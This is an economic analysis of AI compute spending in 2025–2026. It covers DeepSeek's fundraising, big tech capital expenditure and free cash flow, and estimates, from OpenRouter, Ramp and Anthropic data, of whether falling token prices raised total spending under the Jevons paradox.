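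Four months later, DeepSeek raised about twice as much. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports a completed round of $15 billion, almost double the original target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports nearly $16 billion and lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Including the June round, the total is $22–23 billion.

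The money was for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring, according to a Shanghai Securities News report that Global Times summarized. DeepSeek did not comment. Computing power was apparently the priority. According to earlier reports, DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. An industry analyst quoted by Shanghai Securities News believed DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5–8 trillion in 2027.

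The sum would pay for about 4,000 final runs like V3's. A fairer comparison is with DeepSeek's spending as a company, which was perhaps $500 million a year when it built V3. At that rate the new money would have lasted over 40 years, though investors presumably expect it to be spent much faster.

The sum is modest by American standards, about a tenth of what Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. If DeepSeek spent all of it on data centres at the American price of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would get about 0.6 gigawatts of capacity.

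DeepSeek's fundraising is evidence against the view that its methods had made large budgets unnecessary, since the company knew those methods best and still sought more money. It is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes the round as part of an effort to keep up with leading Western companies, which DeepSeek might have needed to do whether or not its training had become cheaper. DeepSeek may also have wanted more chips all along but lacked the money until R1's fame made it attractive to investors.

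### Did efficiency cause the rise?

Some writers treat the growth in spending as proof of the Jevons paradox. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) noted that compute was getting much cheaper while total spending kept climbing, and called this "Classic Jevons Paradox". Taboga pointed to Nvidia's revenue, which rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and called the increase "Jevons paradox in practice".

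Both observations are correct, but neither establishes the cause. Elsewhere in the same paper, Taboga avoids attributing share-price movements to DeepSeek because so much else happened in those few days. The same caution applies even more to the near doubling of Nvidia's revenue, since far more happened over that year.

Spending totals alone don't show whether efficiency gains raised or lowered spending, because there is no evidence of what companies would have spent without those gains. The four companies' capital expenditure will rise about 2.9-fold between 2024 and 2026 if they meet their guidance, but that figure combines the effect of efficiency with the effect of everything else. The same increase would result if efficiency alone raised spending by half and other causes almost doubled it, or if efficiency alone halved spending and other causes raised it nearly sixfold.

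The rise in spending had many other causes. Large data centres take about two years to build, so companies were still paying in 2026 for projects they had begun before they heard of V3. Models became more useful, and reasoning models and agents needed more computation for each task. Demand exceeded supply. Companies also feared falling behind competitors, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described AI to investors as a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Investors and lenders were willing to provide the money.

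Several of these factors are hard to separate from efficiency. For example, cheaper tokens make agents worth using, so some of the demand for agents may be a response to efficiency. But models also had to become reliable enough to complete long tasks, and developers achieved that partly by spending more on training. Total spending does not show how much each contributed.

Meta told investors in October 2026 that its AI, Muse, was very expensive to run but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same quarter, it raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion. Meta evidently hoped to use the efficiency gains to increase profit rather than to buy fewer chips. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a company with cheaper methods will buy less hardware, although Meta also had a reason to reassure shareholders about its costs.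 We can't tell from it what Meta would have spent if it had expected no improvement.

In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital expenditure in the first quarter, and by its count they spent $156.1 billion. This accuracy cannot show that V3 had no effect, because the data available for the projection already included a year of spending after V3. A smooth trend therefore proves little about V3's effect, though a break in the trend might have been informative.

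The totals can still rule out the most dramatic prediction. Emanuel's naive calculation had demand for compute falling by a factor of 25 or 30. If a cut that large had happened, other causes would have had to raise spending about 70- to 90-fold in two years to produce the 2.9-fold rise. Nothing in the companies' budgets or customer numbers suggests growth on that scale. A much smaller saving, such as a third, could easily go unnoticed in the totals.

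### Can the companies keep paying?

In January 2025 investors feared that AI companies would need too few chips, but by late 2026 the concern was whether the companies could afford all the chips they were buying.

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. All but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Alphabet's was −$9.1 billion, though this included a European fine and the cost of building up stocks of its own AI chips for sale.

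A company in this position must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly for leases that had not yet begun. Such contracts make it harder to cut spending quickly if income is lower than expected. Jassy insisted that Amazon could fund its plans.

Amazon said that its cloud division could grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, but the company's results still disappointed Wall Street, according to Fitzgerald.

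Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had been more optimistic in August. It acknowledged that the largest developers were planning projects worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits and perhaps beyond what they could raise themselves. But after studying Anthropic's expansion, it concluded that finance was unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier compute. That judgement came before the third-quarter results, which lowered the four large companies' free cash flow over the preceding year from $151 billion to $62 billion.

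If spending falls in 2027, the fall will need as much care to interpret as the rise, though people will probably say it vindicates those who cited DeepSeek to argue against big budgets. If the leading developers' income keeps growing but lenders demand much higher interest, financing is a more likely cause than cheap training. If instead customers move to cheap open-weight models and the leaders can no longer earn back the cost of their training runs, that would support the argument that followers copy too quickly.

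## Has the use of AI grown faster than its price has fallen?

Businesses spent far more on AI in late 2026 than at the start of 2025, although the average token cost them less than half as much. Most of that growth came before August 2026. From August to October, prices kept falling but spending barely rose, and several commentators declared that the Jevons paradox no longer held.

Developers hope to pay for larger training runs with income from users, so they need that income to grow as well as token usage. Price cuts raise their income only if the elasticity of demand is above one.

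### Two prices that move in opposite directions

The price of a fixed level of AI capability is falling fast. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) cites MIT researchers who found that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and an Epoch AI estimate of about 13-fold for completing a task to a given standard. But the MIT researchers found that the cost of running the newest models on such tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because each generation is larger and reasons for longer.

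Prices have fallen sharply for customers content with last year's quality, but those who always want the best model at full effort may pay more than before. The cost of using a single model can also vary widely with its effort setting. At maximum effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used 218 million output tokens on a standard set of tests, almost three times as many as the median model, and cost about $10 per task. At low effort, it used about a tenth as many tokens.

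The average price depends on which models customers choose, and it sometimes rises. Vercel, whose service passes developers' requests to many models, reported that its customers paid almost 20% more per token in May 2026 than in April. They also used 20% more tokens, so their spending rose by 43%.

The Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index measures the price of language model tokens, but it has been mistaken for a measure of total spending. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) cited it when reporting that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and quoted an economist who called this "Jevons paradox in action". Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes the index as the average price per million tokens, weighted by expenditure. If a company spends $50 on tokens at $10 per million and $50 on tokens at $0.10 per million, its expenditure-weighted average price is $5.05, though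 it paid only about $0.20 per million overall. The index can therefore double because buyers move their money to more expensive models, even if they spend no more in total.

The token is also an unreliable unit. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, recent Claude models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones did. Token counts therefore rise without any extra work, and the same text costs more to process even if the price per token stays the same.

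### What OpenRouter's customers did

The most consistent figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, paid token use there grew 44-fold, the average price fell by 83%, and spending rose 7.6-fold. A 44-fold increase in use at 17% of the original price would raise spending about 7.5-fold, close to the reported figure.

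If the fall in price caused all of the growth, the elasticity was:

ln(44) ÷ ln(44 ÷ 7.6) ≈ 2.2

Lower prices were almost certainly not the only cause of the growth in token use. Models improved during those ten months, new customers arrived, and some existing AI users presumably moved to OpenRouter from other sellers. The figures exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from developers, so a company that switches from buying directly to buying through OpenRouter is counted as new demand. The next table shows how the estimate changes if these other causes would have raised token use even at constant prices.

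| Growth in use from causes other than price | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 |
| 7.6-fold | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.4 |

OpenRouter's measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. In the last four weeks of data, customers used 39% more tokens than in the previous four weeks but spent about the same, which implies an elasticity of one.

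Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, was right that spending on OpenRouter had stopped growing, but mistakenly used these data to argue that the elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". At an elasticity of zero, token use would not have grown, and spending would have fallen by 28% along with the price.

### The stall in Ramp's data

Ramp, a payments company, tracks what American businesses on its platform spend on AI. Its data cover a longer period, but the published series are inconsistent. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis, uses three of them from January 2025 to November 2026. Token use rose 84.8-fold, spending rose 28.8-fold, and the average price fell to 46% of its starting level. But with that rise in use and fall in price, spending should have risen 39-fold. For the use and spending figures both to be right, the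 price must have fallen to 34% of its starting level.

The likeliest explanation is that the series cover different purchases or customers. Kharazian, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, says that Ramp's daily token data come from a somewhat more technical group of firms than its main index. Kharazian is Ramp's lead economist. The company also counts subscriptions, coding agents and direct token purchases separately, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

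The mismatch has a large effect on the elasticity. Tunguz estimated an elasticity of 4.3 from a shorter comparison in which use rose 11.1-fold and the price fell by 43%. Spending rose 4.7-fold in that comparison, and calculating the price as spending divided by use gives an elasticity of 2.8. Both estimates again assume that the fall in price caused all the growth in use.

Whichever series is right, spending grew a lot. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. It also reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its president then questioned whether the money had been well spent.

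Growth in token spending nearly stopped after July. *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* (资本记事, 2026), a Chinese financial commentary, reports figures from Ramp's co-chief executive, who said that the Jevons paradox had broken down. Spending grew by 42% in July, by 1.5% in August and September combined, and by 1.65% in October. The total increase over the three months after July was about 3%. If the average price fell by a quarter over those months, as Ramp's price readings roughly suggest, the elasticity was about 1.1.

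Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the average price at $0.68 per million tokens in early September, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. (Another Ramp page gives $0.72 for April, probably because it used a different sample or method rather than because the price fell that far in a month.) OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices, and customers were moving to cheaper models. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, as some companies made standard models the default for their staff.

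Most of this shift was to cheaper models from the same American companies. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-weight models, and that figure may be too high because Ramp counts every firm that uses a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

According to Fortune (2026), the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's income from businesses. Their median monthly spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. But Ramp had first put the July figure at about $7,400 and raised it when late transactions arrived. If the August figure rises by the same proportion, the fall will be less than 3%. Some of that may be seasonal, because many engineers take holidays in August.

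Companies set AI budgets in dollars, which is a simple reason to expect an elasticity near one. Dubach imagines a bank that has approved $2 million for AI to review contracts. If the price falls tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but its head of operations would struggle to argue that a cheaper product deserves a larger budget. SemiAnalysis interviewed more than 50 companies and found that most had a hard cap on AI use. It still concluded that businesses were spending and finding new uses, and that reports of a slowdown were exaggerated.

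According to 资本记事, Ramp's data to 15 November showed use up 27.2% and spending up 12% on the previous period, with the price down to $0.45 per million tokens. These figures imply an elasticity of about 1.9, higher than in the weak months before it, but a single reading is no more conclusive than those months were.

### Anthropic's revenue and its price cuts

Anthropic's accounts include the direct contracts that Ramp and OpenRouter miss. The company published its third-quarter results in November 2026 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its planned share sale. Revenue was $17 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous three months and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter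 to 47% in the third.

The filing also estimates that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion at the same level of use. Greater use therefore added about $6 billion, and lower prices offset about a tenth of that.

Measured at second-quarter prices, use grew by 52%, while the cuts lowered prices by only about 3.4%. These figures give an elasticity of 12, which is too high to be a plausible measure of how customers respond to price. Nearly all the growth must have come from other causes, such as better models, new customers and new uses. If similar causes raised use on OpenRouter by half each quarter, they would account for about a fourfold increase between January and November, and the elasticity there would be about 1.4 instead of 2.2.

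Tunguz sees an earlier launch as a sign that demand is highly elastic. In late 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4.5 at a price that YipitData estimates was 67% lower, and the company's quarterly sales growth then jumped from 48% to 132%. But customers were also getting a new model, so the sales figures don't show how much of the jump was due to the lower price.

A 47% rise in quarterly revenue can be consistent with the stall in Ramp's data, because Ramp's customers made their big increase in July, the first month of the quarter, and the stall began in August. If June's spending is 100, then July's was 142 and September's about 144, for a quarterly average of about 143. Spending was presumably lower in April and May than in June, so Ramp's data would also show quarterly growth of more than 43%.

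Anthropic's adjusted profit also grew more slowly than its revenue. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes items such as share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, so adjusted profit rose by only about 16%, from $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion. Anthropic blamed much of the fall in margin on computing capacity rented under short-term contracts, which cost far more than its long-term deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the amount at $5 billion.

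### Cheaper tokens, dearer chips

GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, Phillips (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Tunguz cites a 48% rise in rents at specialist cloud companies over the past year. Using a different index, 资本记事 reports that rents for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, have risen just as much since late August alone, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million.

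Those last two changes put severe pressure on the margins of a developer that rents chips at the going rate. To keep the same margin, it would need to get about 2.9 times as many tokens from every GPU-hour (1.48 ÷ 0.51). Part of that increase happens automatically, because average prices fall when customers switch to smaller models, which take less computation. Average prices also fall when customers reuse text that the developer has already processed and stored, since Tunguz notes that such tokens cost up to 90% less.

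Phillips concludes that the AI industry charges less than its costs and that the gap is growing. Anthropic's adjusted profit is evidence that this isn't true of every developer, though its shrinking margin fits the trend.

Rising rents are also evidence about the Jevons paradox in its original sense, which concerns how much of a resource people use. Rents rose even though chipmakers were increasing the supply of computing power about 2.5-fold a year, so demand was growing even faster. Total use of compute therefore kept rising while spending on tokens stalled. However, some of that compute went into training, and rents don't show how much.

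GPU rents had begun to fall by late November. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's newest chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to a SemiAnalysis report that 资本记事 summarizes. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. SpaceX offered them to other customers at about $5 an hour, below a recent market price of $6.53. Even at $5 an hour, V3's training run would cost $13.9 million in GPU time, which DeepSeek had priced at $5.6 million.

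### Above, near or below one?

The evidence from August to mid-November 2026 suggests an elasticity near one. OpenRouter's measure was 1.2 for the fourth quarter and 1.0 for the latest four weeks, and Ramp's August to October figures imply about 1.1. Customers' true response to price was probably weaker, because better models and new users were presumably still adding to demand. The short-run elasticity could therefore be slightly below one. That is compatible with Demirer and colleagues' estimate of just above one, because theirs included customers who switched between sellers.

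Over the longer period from January 2025, the raw figures give elasticities of 2 to 4. Adjusting for other causes of growth in use lowers them substantially, perhaps to between 1 and 1.5, but nobody has measured those causes well enough to rule out an elasticity below 1.

An elasticity near one means that price cuts alone bring developers almost no extra income for training. To pay for larger runs, they must either offer models that customers will pay more for or find new customers and uses. Anthropic did this on a huge scale in the first half of 2026. Too few months have passed since August to tell whether customers had reached a lasting spending limit or only the limit of their 2026 budgets, and many will set new budgets for 2027.
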